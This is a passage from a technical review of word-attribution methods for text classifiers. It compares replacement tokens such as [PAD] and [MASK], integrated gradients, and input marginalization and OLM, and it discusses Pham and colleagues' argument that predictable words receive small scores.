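Few studies have compared baseline tokens directly. Kim and colleagues compared [PAD] with [UNK] on 700 sentences from SST-2. They ranked the words by their leave-one-out scores with each filler, then replaced them with words sampled from BERT, starting with the highest-ranked and stopping at 20% of the tokens. They measured the area under the resulting probability curve, which is smaller when the ranking finds words that matter more. The area was 0.528 for [PAD] and 0.517 for [UNK], a difference too small to recommend either.

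The comparison between [PAD] and [MASK] comes from work on integrated gradients. This method starts from a baseline, usually a whole text of one repeated filler, and moves to the real text in small steps through the space of embeddings, adding up how strongly the output responds to each word on the way. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) already treated the baseline and the number of steps as settings to vary. Enguehard ran the method with both fillers on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using SST-2 and two other collections of film reviews.

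Enguehard also proposed a variant that moves only one word along a path from the filler to its real value and keeps the rest of the text intact. He shows that the word's contributions along this path add up to the prediction on the full text minus the prediction with that word replaced, which is the leave-one-out score. He then divides all scores in a text by a common factor, which does not change their order. Apart from numerical error, the variant therefore ranks words exactly as leave-one-out does with the same filler.

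The table gives the average fall in predicted probability after removing the 20% of tokens with the highest scores. A larger fall is better.

| Dataset and classifier | Whole text, [PAD] | Whole text, [MASK] | One word, [PAD] | One word, [MASK] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.466 | 0.473 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.398 | 0.440 |
| SST-2, BERT | 0.235 | 0.345 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
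| IMDB, DistilBERT | 0.186 | 0.534 | 0.585 | 0.564 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 0.169 | 0.441 | 0.291 | 0.404 |
| IMDB, BERT | 0.117 | 0.302 | 0.352 | 0.364 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | 0.208 | 0.341 | 0.378 | 0.331 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | 0.151 | 0.354 | 0.318 | 0.361 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 0.201 | 0.307 | 0.360 | 0.390 |

When the filler covers the whole text, [MASK] does better than [PAD] in all nine cases, by between 0.11 and 0.35. When it covers one word, the advantage mostly disappears. [MASK] is better in six of the nine cases, and the two fillers never differ by more than 0.05 for BERT and DistilBERT. Enguehard concludes that the variant is robust to the choice of token. That seems right for BERT and DistilBERT, but less so for RoBERTa, where [MASK] is better on every dataset and by 0.11 on IMDB.

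The same experiments include a simpler gradient method that has no baseline, so its results should be identical in the [PAD] and [MASK] runs unless the test also changed. On the measure in the table, they differ by less than 0.01. They differ much more on another of Enguehard's measures, based on log-odds, where the result for BERT on IMDB is −0.65 in the [PAD] run and −0.29 in the [MASK] run. It is therefore unsafe to compare log-odds results between the runs, but the figures in the table look sound in this respect. They still come from a test that removes words, and a method may gain an advantage if its baseline resembles whatever the test puts in the gaps.

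Sinha Roy and Kundu gave a classifier texts that consisted entirely of [MASK] or entirely of [PAD] and checked how close the output came to zero, as integrated gradients requires of a baseline. At a length of 25 tokens or more, the output was between 0.05 and 0.08 for [MASK] and between 0.69 and 1.12 for [PAD]. But a single [MASK] gave 1.36, almost as high as the 1.40 for a single [PAD], so [MASK] is close to neutral only in long texts. This matters for Hase and colleagues' example of the classifier for single words, in which every explanation depends on the output for a single [MASK].

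Enguehard attributes the advantage of [MASK] to its training, in which it replaced random words, so its embedding should ideally be equally close to every word. This is plausible, but a classifier's output depends on more than distances between embeddings, and the result for a single [MASK] shows that the token can bias the output towards one class.

### Which filler disturbs the classifier least

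Hase and colleagues made the broadest comparison of replacements, but they measured the classifier's loss of accuracy, not the quality of the resulting explanations. For SNLI and for SST-2, they fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa with ten random seeds each, on 10,000 training examples. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from new texts. The five replacements were attention masking, [MASK], deletion, the zero vector and marginalization, which fills the gaps with samples from a language model. They did not test [PAD] or [UNK].

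Attention masking and [MASK] did best throughout. The better of the two beat the third-best replacement by up to 1.61 percentage points for BERT on SNLI and 2.42 on SST-2, and by up to 5.48 and 4.72 for RoBERTa. Deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than attention masking for RoBERTa on SST-2. The zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than [MASK] for BERT on SST-2. Marginalization, which should produce the most natural texts, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. For classifiers with ordinary training, Hase and colleagues recommend attention masking or [MASK]. (If the classifier has seen gaps in training, the differences between replacements almost vanish.)

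Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how far a text lies outside the training distribution. Since every method removes the same share of the tokens, they attribute differences in accuracy to the replacement. This is reasonable for the fixed replacements, because none of them adds a word with its own meaning, so a larger loss of accuracy probably reflects a stranger input. Even here, accuracy cannot be the only criterion, since putting the original word back would not reduce accuracy but would not remove anything either. A fine-tuned BERT may also have kept some of its ability to infer a hidden word from the context. In that case, [MASK] preserves accuracy partly because the model can still recover some of what the word contributed.

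The proxy fails more seriously for marginalization, because a plausible new word can change the correct label. If a language model turns "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" into a review that begins with "wonderful", and the classifier labels it positive, the experiment counts an error even though the input may be quite ordinary. In natural language inference, swapping one noun in the hypothesis can turn entailment into contradiction. When half or more of the tokens are replaced, the new text may share little with the original except its label.

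The experiment also gave the fixed replacements an advantage. For these, according to the supplement, Hase and colleagues removed ten different random sets of tokens from each text and took the majority vote of the ten predictions. They used only one set for marginalization because it was too slow to repeat. If a single prediction were right 75% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority of ten would be right about 95% of the time, with ties broken at random. Errors on the same text are not independent, so the real benefit must be smaller, but it could account for a good part of a 10-point gap.

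The averaging may also have put marginalization at a disadvantage. Hase and colleagues drew ten completed texts from the language model for each set of gaps. Their formula, as printed, also weights each text by its probability, although the sampling already favours probable texts. When many tokens are missing, these probabilities can differ by orders of magnitude, so if the software followed the formula, a single text may often have determined the result. The comparison therefore supports the ranking of the fixed replacements, but it is weak evidence that marginalization produces stranger inputs.

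### Whether [MASK] is a fair choice

The good results for [MASK] cast some doubt on Kim and colleagues' decision to leave it out because it is absent from fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues also define "out-of-distribution" by the fine-tuning data when a model has been fine-tuned, and they give [MASK] as an example of an unfamiliar token. Yet in their experiment, it disturbed the classifiers less than almost any other replacement.

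The two findings are compatible, because BERT can have learned about a token in pre-training even if the token is absent from the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning usually changes the pre-trained weights only moderately, so much of what BERT learned about [MASK] is likely to survive. This defence does not apply to the LSTMs that Kim and colleagues trained for the task, which used BERT's tokenizer but not its weights. In these LSTMs, [MASK] is a vocabulary entry with an untrained embedding, so the objection applies in full.

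The objection would also count against [PAD] and [UNK], because fine-tuning texts contain [PAD] only at the end and [UNK] only rarely. Kim and colleagues may therefore have compared marginalization with two weak fillers on their BERT classifier and left out a stronger one. No study has tested all six fixed replacements on the same classifier with the same measure. [MASK] has generally done well in comparisons on BERT-type networks, though Enguehard's figures suggest that its benefit over [PAD] may be slight when a single word is missing.

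### Classifiers without a mask token

Many classifiers today are generative language models that are prompted to say whether a review is positive or negative. Most are autoregressive, meaning they learned to predict each token from the ones before it. They were not trained to fill in words hidden in the middle of a text, so they usually have no counterpart to [MASK]. Enguehard uses [PAD] instead for GPT-2, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest [PAD] or the zero vector for GPT models in general. These researchers thus recommend for these models what they found inferior, or had reason to distrust, in BERT. GPT-2 as released has no padding token, so users commonly substitute its end-of-text marker.

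Some generative models do have trained markers for missing text. T5 learned in pre-training to fill in stretches of text that special tokens had replaced. *Token Prediction as Implicit Classification to Identify LLM-Generated Text* (2023) fine-tuned T5 to recognise which language model had written a text and explained its predictions with integrated gradients, but used a baseline made entirely of padding instead of those special tokens. Researchers' habits seem to influence the choice of filler as much as the model's training does.

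Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* that deleting tokens or replacing them with padding can produce unnatural inputs, on which the model's output may be unreliable. Their software library, Captum, which is widely used to explain neural networks, lets the user choose a replacement that suits the context. For example, in a prompt about a lawyer named Dave who lives in Palm Coast, Florida, the user might replace the city with Seattle or with a city drawn at random from a list.

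A hand-picked replacement keeps the text readable, but the score then depends on which word is chosen. "Brilliant" will seem much more important when replaced with "dreadful" than with "decent". Real words can also produce odd combinations. Changing only the city in the example puts Seattle in Florida, so Miglani and colleagues suggest replacing city and state together.

Miglani and colleagues also show that removing units larger than a word reduces the out-of-distribution problem. They had a model classify the review "I really liked the movie, it had a captivating plot!" using a prompt that included four other reviews with their correct labels. They treated each labelled review as one feature and compared the prompt with a version that had no examples. Removing an example leaves a normal prompt, so there is little reason to suspect that the resulting change in the model's confidence is an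 artefact. All four examples lowered the model's confidence in "Positive", including one that was itself positive. This method works for examples in a prompt, but it does not show which word in the review mattered.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the problem has to be fixed in training. An autoregressive model has never learned to represent a position with no information, so a zero vector, a random token or an arbitrary mask is out-of-distribution for it. Their own model, Steerling-8B, is a masked diffusion model trained to restore tokens replaced with [MASK]. The share of tokens masked in each text varied randomly from none to all, whereas BERT's pre-training masked only about 15%. Prompts with one or many masked words therefore resemble Steerling-8B's training data but not GPT-2's, and heavily masked prompts are closer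 to Steerling-8B's training data than to BERT's.

The guarantee covers the model as its developers trained it. If someone fine-tunes such a model on labelled reviews without any masks, [MASK] will again be absent from the data it learned the task from, as it is for a fine-tuned BERT. The remedy is also available only to people who can choose how a language model is trained. Anyone explaining an existing autoregressive classifier must still either pick a replacement that the model has never learned to treat as a gap or fill the gap with real words.

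## Averaging over plausible replacement words

One can replace a removed word with many plausible words in turn and average the classifier's outputs, instead of choosing one filler. In 2020, Kim and colleagues proposed this for text classifiers under the name input marginalization, and Harbecke and Alt proposed it as OLM, for occlusion and language modelling. Both methods subtract an estimate of $m$, the average output over ordinary completed sentences, from the prediction on the original text. This should largely remove the classifier's response to a strange filler from the score.

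The idea came from research on images. In 2017 Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues averaged over possible pixel values in PredDiff, but Kim and colleagues object that PredDiff assumes a Gaussian distribution, which real pixels do not follow. Text is easier because the vocabulary is finite and a masked language model gives every entry a probability, so one can compute the average term by term.

### Input marginalization

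Kim and colleagues take the probabilities from pre-trained BERT. This language model is separate from the classifier, even where the classifier is itself a fine-tuned BERT. Scoring the token at position $i$ for class $c$ takes four steps:

1. Replace the token with [MASK] and run BERT, which gives a probability $p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary $V$.
2. Put each candidate $w$ into the gap in turn and run the classifier on the completed text, which gives $f_c(x_{\setminus i}, w)$.
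3. Multiply each output by the candidate's probability and add up the products.
4. Convert the sum and the original prediction to log-odds and subtract.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$m_i = \sum_{w \in V} p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f_c(x_{\setminus i}, w)$$

$$\mathrm{score}_i = \log_2 \frac{f_c(x)}{1-f_c(x)} - \log_2 \frac{m_i}{1-m_i}$$

The classifier receives only real tokens, never [MASK]. The candidate replacements include the original token, so a token that BERT gives a probability close to 1 has a score near zero.

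Kim and colleagues derive the sum from the rules of probability, as the chance of the class when the token is unknown. Strictly, this holds only if both factors come from the same distribution, but here two separately trained networks produce them. It is safer to read $m_i$ as the classifier's average output, weighted by the probabilities BERT assigns to the replacement words.

The method averages probabilities before converting them to log-odds. If two equally likely candidates give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50, their average is 0.745, or 1.55 bits. Averaging their log-odds would give 3.31 bits. When the classifier is nearly certain, a few candidates that change its prediction can therefore account for most of a token's score.

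### The comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun."

The classifier's original prediction for this sentence was 0.979, or 5.54 bits. The second comma scored about 2.5 bits when it was replaced with [PAD]. Input marginalization instead replaces the comma with candidates such as "a", for which the classifier gives 0.977, and "not", for which it gives 0.457. BERT assigns these two words probabilities of only 0.009 and 0.002.

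Kim and colleagues do not state the comma's final score. One can estimate it by assuming, as they do not, that the comma itself takes all the remaining probability, 0.989:

$$m = 0.989 \times 0.979 + 0.009 \times 0.977 + 0.002 \times 0.457 \approx 0.978$$

This average is 5.47 bits, so the comma scores about 0.07 bits, roughly one thirty-fifth of its score with [PAD]. The published version of Kim and colleagues' figure also has an unexplained 0.978 beside the comma, which could be BERT's probability for the comma or the averaged output. The score is about 0.07 bits under both readings.

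Nearly all of this small score comes from "not". BERT assigns "a" more than four times the probability of "not", but "a" hardly changes the prediction, so "not" lowers the average more than fifty times as much as "a" does. If BERT had given "not" a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.002, and lowered the comma's probability by the same amount, the comma would have scored 0.60 bits. The score is much smaller than with [PAD], but it depends on how accurately BERT estimates the probability of an unlikely replacement.

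### Leaving out improbable candidates

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, most of which have a negligible probability in any position. Kim and colleagues therefore kept only candidates above a probability threshold. They compared the resulting scores with those from the sum over the full vocabulary, and also tried keeping a fixed number of the most probable candidates.

| Rule | Average number of candidates | Correlation with the full sum |
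|---|---|---|
| Probability above 10⁻⁶ | 3,186 | 0.9999 |
| Probability above 10⁻⁵ | 791 | 0.9999 |
| Probability above 10⁻⁴ | 171 | 0.9988 |
| Probability above 10⁻³ | 33 | 0.9928 |
| The 1,000 most probable | 1,000 | 0.9958 |
| The 100 most probable | 100 | 0.9823 |

They chose a threshold of 10⁻⁵, which keeps about 2.6% of the vocabulary and hardly changes the scores. A threshold also works better than a fixed number of candidates. A threshold of 10⁻³ keeps 33 candidates on average, yet comes closer to the full sum than the 100 most probable candidates do. This is probably because the number of plausible words varies by position. Few tokens fit where the comma stood, but hundreds of nouns could complete "It's a …", and a fixed limit cuts off many of them.

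*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) re-examined the method on BERT classifiers using only the ten most probable candidates. On average, these held 81% of the probability on SST-2 and 90% on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations. Pham and colleagues report slightly different numbers from those with the 10⁻⁵ threshold, but the same conclusions. The shortcut therefore seems adequate for comparing methods over a whole dataset, but it may not preserve the explanation of every text.

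After dropping candidates, one has to divide the sum by the total probability of those that remain. Otherwise the missing probability counts as evidence against the class. Suppose the classifier gives 0.979 whichever candidate fills the gap. The token should then score zero. If the remaining candidates have 99% of the probability, the sum without the division is 0.969 and the token scores 0.57 bits. If they have 81%, it scores 3.6 bits, more than the comma does with [PAD]. Kim and colleagues include the division in their formula but omit it from their algorithm, so anyone reimplementing the method should follow the formula.

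### Cost, and removing several tokens

SST-2 texts average about 20 tokens, according to Pham and colleagues. For a text of this length, leave-one-out needs 20 classifier runs in addition to the run on the original text. Summing over all candidates needs about 610,000 runs, applying the 10⁻⁵ threshold about 15,800, and using only the ten most probable candidates 200. BERT adds only 20 runs, because one run gives the probabilities of all candidates for a position.

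The cost grows much faster when one removes several tokens together, for example to find out what "brilliant" and "superb" contribute jointly. Kim and colleagues extend the sum to every pair of candidates $(v, w)$ for positions $i$ and $j$, and split the probability of a pair into two factors:

$$p(v, w \mid x_{\setminus i,j}) = p(w \mid x_{\setminus i,j})\; p(v \mid x_{\setminus i}, w)$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}, w$ is the text with $w$ at position $j$ and a gap at $i$. BERT first predicts position $j$ with both tokens masked, then predicts position $i$ once for each candidate $w$ inserted at $j$. If each position has 791 candidates, replacing a pair of tokens takes about 626,000 classifier runs, and replacing three takes nearly 500 million.

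The order in which words are filled in can also matter. BERT was trained to predict hidden words separately, and its training does not guarantee that starting with position $i$ would give the same joint probabilities as starting with another position. Harbecke expects the language model's errors to accumulate when it replaces several words.

Sampling replacements makes it practical to score larger sets of words. *Using Interpretation Methods for Model Enhancement* (2024) describes training a classifier with attribution scores, guided by words that humans have marked. Scoring these words one at a time becomes impractical for long texts with many marked words, so the adapted method replaces the whole set at once and averages over a limited number of replacements. This gives the set one joint score, which does not show how much each word contributed.

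Averaging has not displaced fixed fillers. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), a study of large language models, still replaces words with a [MASK] token and calls token replacement standard for text. Researchers may avoid averaging partly because it takes more computation and requires a second model whose errors affect the scores.

### Choosing the language model

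Kim and colleagues tested how much the scores depend on the source of the probabilities. They explained the same BERT sentiment classifier in four ways:

| Source of the probabilities | Which candidates dominate the average |
|---|---|
| Uniform | None; every vocabulary entry has a probability of 1/30,522 |
| Word frequency | Tokens common in the training data, whatever the context |
| Pre-trained BERT | Tokens that fit the context in general English |
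| BERT trained further on SST-2 | Tokens that fit the context in film reviews |

Kim and colleagues considered the explanations from the uniform distribution inaccurate, and word frequency gave only slightly clearer ones. This is expected, since both distributions ignore context. Most of the 30,522 vocabulary entries would make nonsense of any given sentence, and frequent words such as "the" fit only some positions. Averaging over such candidates brings back the unfamiliar inputs that the method should avoid.

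Pre-trained BERT highlighted the expected words but also gave considerable scores to "film" and "movie". Kim and colleagues then trained it for two more epochs on the SST-2 texts. The score of "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. The adapted model may have predicted these two words more easily, or its alternatives may have suited film reviews better, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

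Kim and colleagues regard the last result as the most reasonable because "film" and "movie" express no sentiment. This is a judgement of plausibility, not faithfulness, since the classifier may have learned to associate "movie" with unfavourable reviews. There is still a good argument for the adapted model, because the ideal weights are the probabilities of words in the task's texts. But the classifier was the same in all four runs, so the score of "movie" fell by almost half only because the language model changed. Scores from different language models are therefore not directly comparable.

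Even after further training, some completed texts may be grammatical but unsuited to the task, such as a sentence that expresses no opinion. Harbecke suggests training another network to classify whether a completed text resembles the dataset and using its output to adjust the weights. This would add a third model to the explanation.

### OLM and OLM-S

Harbecke and Alt use the same average but subtract it as a plain probability:

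$$r_i = f_c(x) - \sum_{w} p_{\mathrm{LM}}(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f_c(x_{\setminus i}, w)$$

They estimate the sum by drawing 100 replacements from BERT for each word or punctuation mark. The classifier needs to process each distinct replacement only once, so the amount of computation depends on the position. The 100 draws for "forced" in "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" contained 73 different words. Harbecke's draws for the comma in "good film, but very glum." contained only 15 different replacements, and for the full stop BERT suggested only a full stop.

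Harbecke and Alt also define a companion measure, OLM-S, where the S stands for sensitivity. It is the standard deviation of the classifier's outputs over the replacements:

$$s_i = \sqrt{\sum_{w} p_{\mathrm{LM}}(w \mid x_{\setminus i}) \left(f_c(x_{\setminus i}, w) - m_i\right)^2}$$

This formula does not include $f_c(x)$, the prediction with the original word, so OLM-S describes the position rather than the word in it. It is the same for "masterpiece" and "disaster" in "It 's a … .". Harbecke suggests using OLM-S alongside OLM rather than as an attribution score, for example to check whether other words would have mattered in a position where the actual word has little effect.

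The sentence about the glum film shows how the two measures work. It counts as positive in SST-2, and Harbecke's RoBERTa classifier gives it a probability of 0.98 for positive. He lists every replacement that BERT supplied at least twice. Averages over these words alone give the following approximate results:

| Word | Frequent replacements (times drawn) | Average probability of positive | OLM | OLM-S |
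|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good (34), nice (10) | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| film | looking (11), news (5) | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| , | , (84), art (2), quality (2) | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| but | but (87), and (3) | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| very | not (22), still (10), very (10) | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| glum | bad (26), short (11) | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| . | . (100) | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The largest values are close to the maxima Harbecke reports across all draws, 0.57 for OLM and 0.48 for OLM-S. Deletion and [UNK] attribute the prediction almost entirely to "good", with a score of 0.98. OLM gives "good" a much lower score, partly because BERT often puts "good" back and some alternatives are also favourable. OLM gives its highest score to "film", because the classifier usually switches to negative when another noun follows "good". For instance, the classifier gives "good idea, but very glum."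 a probability of only 0.001 of being positive. Harbecke infers that the effect of "good" depends on the noun after it.

This pattern extends beyond one sentence. In Harbecke's thesis, scores from the two fixed replacements, deletion and [UNK], have average correlations of 0.73 on MNLI and 0.64 on SST-2, higher than the correlation of either with OLM.

OLM-S also indicates how precise an OLM score is. With 100 independent draws, the standard error of the average is one tenth of the standard deviation. For "film", the standard error is about 0.05, so repeating the procedure could easily move the score from 0.57 to 0.52 or 0.62. Repeating it would hardly change the comma's score.

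Sampling is less suitable for log-odds than for probability differences. In Kim and colleagues' sentence, "not" has a probability of 0.002 in place of the comma, so the chance that it appears among 100 draws is about 18%. The comma's score is about 0.33 bits if "not" appears once and almost zero if it does not appear, and neither is close to the 0.07 bits from the weighted sum. When the score is a probability difference, one appearance of "not" changes it by only 0.005.

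### One replacement for one word

The averages include only sentences in which exactly one token fills the gap. Harbecke considers this too restrictive, since the natural alternative to a word may be a phrase or nothing. BERT can also fill the gap with a fragment of a longer word, which leaves the sentence malformed. He suggests using the language model to build longer words from several fragments.

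The words around the gap can restrict the candidates even when they carry little meaning. Removing "relies" from "The film relies on its star" leaves "on", which makes verbs that take this preposition, such as "depends" and "focuses", more likely. Verbs such as "wastes" and "flatters" are unlikely to appear, although a writer could have used them by dropping "on", so the average covers too narrow a range of alternatives. Harbecke mentions generating a new sentence from the remaining information as a possible solution, but a network would have to identify what kind of information is missing before it could supply an alternative.

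### Resampling the context instead

Sampling-and-occlusion, which Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, introduced a year earlier, also uses a language model but varies a different part of the text. It keeps the word or phrase to be scored and replaces the words around it. For each new context, it measures how much the classifier's output changes when padding tokens replace the phrase, and it averages these changes:

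$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ s(p, c_k) - s(\text{padding}, c_k) \right]$$

Here $p$ is the phrase, $c_k$ is the text around it with newly sampled neighbouring words, and $s$ is the classifier's output before it is converted to a probability. Jin and colleagues sampled 20 versions of the 10 neighbouring words from an LSTM language model they had trained on the task's training data.

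Jin and colleagues aim to measure a phrase's importance independently of its context. In "not interesting", ordinary leave-one-out can give "interesting" a negative score, because removing it makes the phrase less unfavourable. The word should get a positive score when its importance is averaged over many contexts, since most of them lack "not". Jin and colleagues then score "not interesting" as a unit to show how the combination reverses the meaning.

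Kim and colleagues object that sampling-and-occlusion does not solve the out-of-distribution problem, because it still replaces the phrase with padding. Averaging can reduce the part of the artefact that varies between contexts. But if padding pushes the classifier towards negative in nearly every context, the average retains that shift.

Jin and colleagues compared word scores with the coefficients of a linear classifier that ignores word order. For BERT on SST-2, the correlation was 0.63 for sampling-and-occlusion and 0.22 for ordinary leave-one-out. This comparison favours context-free scores because each word has the same coefficient wherever it appears, so it does not show which method better explains an individual prediction. Their test of different contexts is more relevant to the choice of replacement. Filling the neighbouring positions with plausible sampled words gave much higher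 correlations than filling them with padding, although Jin and colleagues kept padding for the phrase itself.

### What the averaged score measures

Harbecke describes OLM as measuring the additional information a word gives the classifier. The rest of the text makes some words more likely than others in that position. The score is the difference between the prediction with the actual word and the average prediction across possible words, weighted by how likely each one is.

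The sign of an averaged score depends on the replacement words. The unfavourable word "glum" supports the positive class with a score of about 0.5. BERT's most frequent suggestion was "bad", which would have made the prediction negative. This score only requires the classifier to treat "glum" as less damaging than many of the likely replacements, not as praise.

Kim and colleagues found a similar effect in a review that begins "It's a bit disappointing that it only manages to be decent". Input marginalization gave "bit" a negative score for the negative class, while replacement with [PAD] did not. They explain that "bit" softens the criticism compared with stronger words such as "very". The general point is sound, but "very" is ungrammatical after "a" here, so it probably contributed little to the average. Identifying the words that produced the score would require BERT's actual candidates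 and their probabilities.

Harbecke defends comparing a word with likely alternatives by citing psychological research suggesting that people also judge events against alternatives that come easily to mind. But a reader who sees only a sentence with its words coloured by score does not know what the alternatives were. Showing the most influential replacements beside each score, as Harbecke does for his examples, would make a score with an unexpected sign much easier to interpret.

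If BERT can predict a word with near certainty from its context, the score is close to zero however strongly the classifier responds to that word. Harbecke accepts this result because such a word adds almost no information to the rest of the text.

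## Why predictable words receive small scores

Pham and colleagues, who published a peer-reviewed version of their article in 2022, see these near-zero scores as a theoretical flaw in input marginalization.

Their argument follows from the formula for the average. Let $q$ be BERT's probability for the original word, and let $a$ be the classifier's average output over all the other candidates, weighted by their probabilities. Whenever BERT restores the original word, the classifier receives the original text and its output is $f(x)$. The average is therefore

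$$m = q\,f(x) + (1-q)\,a$$

and subtracting it from $f(x)$ gives the score:

$$f(x) - m = (1-q)\,[f(x) - a]$$

Both $f(x)$ and $a$ are probabilities, so they cannot differ by more than 1, and the size of the score cannot exceed $1-q$. This limit depends only on BERT, so it is the same for every classifier.

### "Hot air balloons"

Pham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pair of sentences from e-SNLI. The premise is "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", the hypothesis is "A group of people prepare cars for racing", and the label is contradiction.

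| Hidden word | BERT's probability for it | BERT's second choice | Largest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.9997 | compressed (0.0001) | 0.0003 |
| air | 0.9877 | water (0.0102) | 0.0123 |
| balloons | 0.9628 | balloon (0.0282) | 0.0372 |

Even if the prediction depended entirely on "hot", the word could not score more than 0.0003. With OLM, there is a 97% chance that all 100 draws return "hot", which makes the score exactly zero.

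Each of the three words is predictable because the other two are still there. With all three removed together, BERT would have to predict what people prepare for takeoff, and it could suggest other aircraft. Pham and colleagues also think that averaging may be more useful for phrases than for single words, though their reason is that removing several adjacent words changes the prediction more.

The example does not show that the classifier relied on "hot". People preparing "compressed air balloons" are still not preparing cars, so a good classifier would probably keep its prediction, which would make a score near zero correct. Pham and colleagues call the score wrong partly because human annotators marked "hot" as important, which is a judgement of plausibility. But their algebra does not depend on the annotators, and the score would be just as small if a classifier did rely on "hot".

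### How often BERT guesses the word

Pham and colleagues measured how common predictable words are by hiding single words in three datasets and comparing BERT's top prediction with the original word. The third dataset, MultiRC, consists of questions about passages and has about 300 tokens per example.

| | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess correct, all words | 48.9% | 59.4% | 64.8% |
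| First guess correct, words that people highlighted | 41.3% | 42.7% | 68.6% |
| BERT's average probability for a correct first guess | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

They use the probability of about 0.81 to derive an "empirical upper-bound" of 0.19 on the score of a word that BERT guesses correctly. Since 0.81 is an average, 0.19 is a typical limit, and the limit for an individual word can be higher or lower. When BERT's first guess is wrong, another word is more probable than the original, so $q$ is below one half and the limit is above one half. BERT's first guess is wrong for about half of all words in SST and for nearly 60% of the highlighted ones.

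Pham and colleagues describe BERT's success at guessing highlighted words as similarly high. That is true of MultiRC, but in e-SNLI the success rate falls from 59% to 43%. In the two datasets of short texts, the words people consider important are harder to guess than the rest, so the limit on predictable words' scores affects them less often.

### The limit in log-odds

The limit of $1-q$ applies to differences in probability, so it applies in full to OLM. Kim and colleagues, however, score words in log-odds, as do Pham and colleagues when they test Kim's method. Pham and colleagues do not convert the limit to log-odds, so the following calculation is not from their article.

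For a given $q$, a word scores highest when every alternative brings the probability of the class down to zero. Then $m = q\,f(x)$, and the score in bits is

$$\log_2 \frac{1 - q\,f(x)}{q\,(1 - f(x))}$$

The last four columns of the table give this maximum for different predictions on the full text.

| BERT's probability for the word | Limit as a probability difference | Bits, $f(x)=0.9$ | Bits, $f(x)=0.99$ | Bits, $f(x)=0.999$ | Bits, $f(x)=0.9999$ |
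|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.19 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 7.9 | 11.2 |
| 0.9877 (like "air") | 0.0123 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| 0.9997 (like "hot") | 0.0003 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

When the classifier gives its predicted class a probability of 0.999, a word with $q = 0.81$ can score 7.9 bits, about three times as much as the comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun." did with [PAD]. If the alternatives lower the probability only to 0.5, the word still scores 6.7 bits. A word like "hot" cannot score more than 0.4 bits.

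If BERT's probability for the word, $q$, and the classifier's probability for the class, $f(x)$, are both close to 1, the limit is roughly $\log_2\left(1 + \frac{1-q}{1-f(x)}\right)$. The limit is about one bit when the two probabilities are equal, and a high score is possible when $f(x)$ is much closer to 1 than $q$ is.

For example, Pham and colleagues report a score of 5.0 bits for "intriguing" in a sentence that begins "among the year's most intriguing explorations", which a BERT classifier labels positive with a probability of 0.9996. This score implies that the average probability over the replacements was about 0.987, a fall of little more than 0.01. The same score would have been possible even if BERT had predicted "intriguing" in that position with a probability of 0.98.

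The objection is therefore strong for words that are almost certain from their context but weak for words that are only likely, at least where the classifier is very confident. This makes Pham and colleagues' other main example less convincing. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979. If the classifier were 99.9% sure of its prediction, the word could score up to 4.5 bits. Its near-zero score would then mean that alternatives such as "rolling" and "casting" left the prediction largely unchanged.

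Pham and colleagues' shortcut of using only BERT's ten most probable candidates tends to make the limit tighter. On SST-2, the ten candidates hold 0.81 of the probability on average. If the original word has 0.70, dividing by 0.81 raises its weight to 0.86. The shortcut's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with those from Kim and colleagues' threshold, so the two versions can differ noticeably on a single text.

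The average scores give the objection mixed support. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average absolute score per token on SST was 0.22 for deletion and 0.17 for input marginalization. On MultiRC the averages were 0.09 and 0.02, but on e-SNLI both were 0.15. BERT guesses more words correctly in e-SNLI than in SST, so predictability alone should have produced a wider gap on e-SNLI than on SST. The artefact in the deletion scores may also explain part of the difference between the methods.

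### Randomizing the classifier

If the language model largely determines a score, the score should change little when the classifier changes. Pham and colleagues checked this with a test that Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The test replaces some or all of a network's parameters with random values and compares the explanations before and after. The parameters hold what the network has learned from the data, so an explanation method that is useful for debugging should be sensitive to them.

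Pham and colleagues re-initialised only the last layer, in three classifiers for SST-2 and three for e-SNLI.

| | Deletion | Input marginalization |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that changed sign, SST-2 | 71.41% | 62.27% |
| Scores that changed sign, e-SNLI | 56.07% | 49.57% |
| Average change in score, SST-2 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Average change in score, e-SNLI | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Scores from input marginalization changed sign less often, and their size changed about 1.5 times less. "Hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero under all three randomizations. However, the reported spread of the sign changes is 17 to 22 percentage points, two to three times the difference between the methods.

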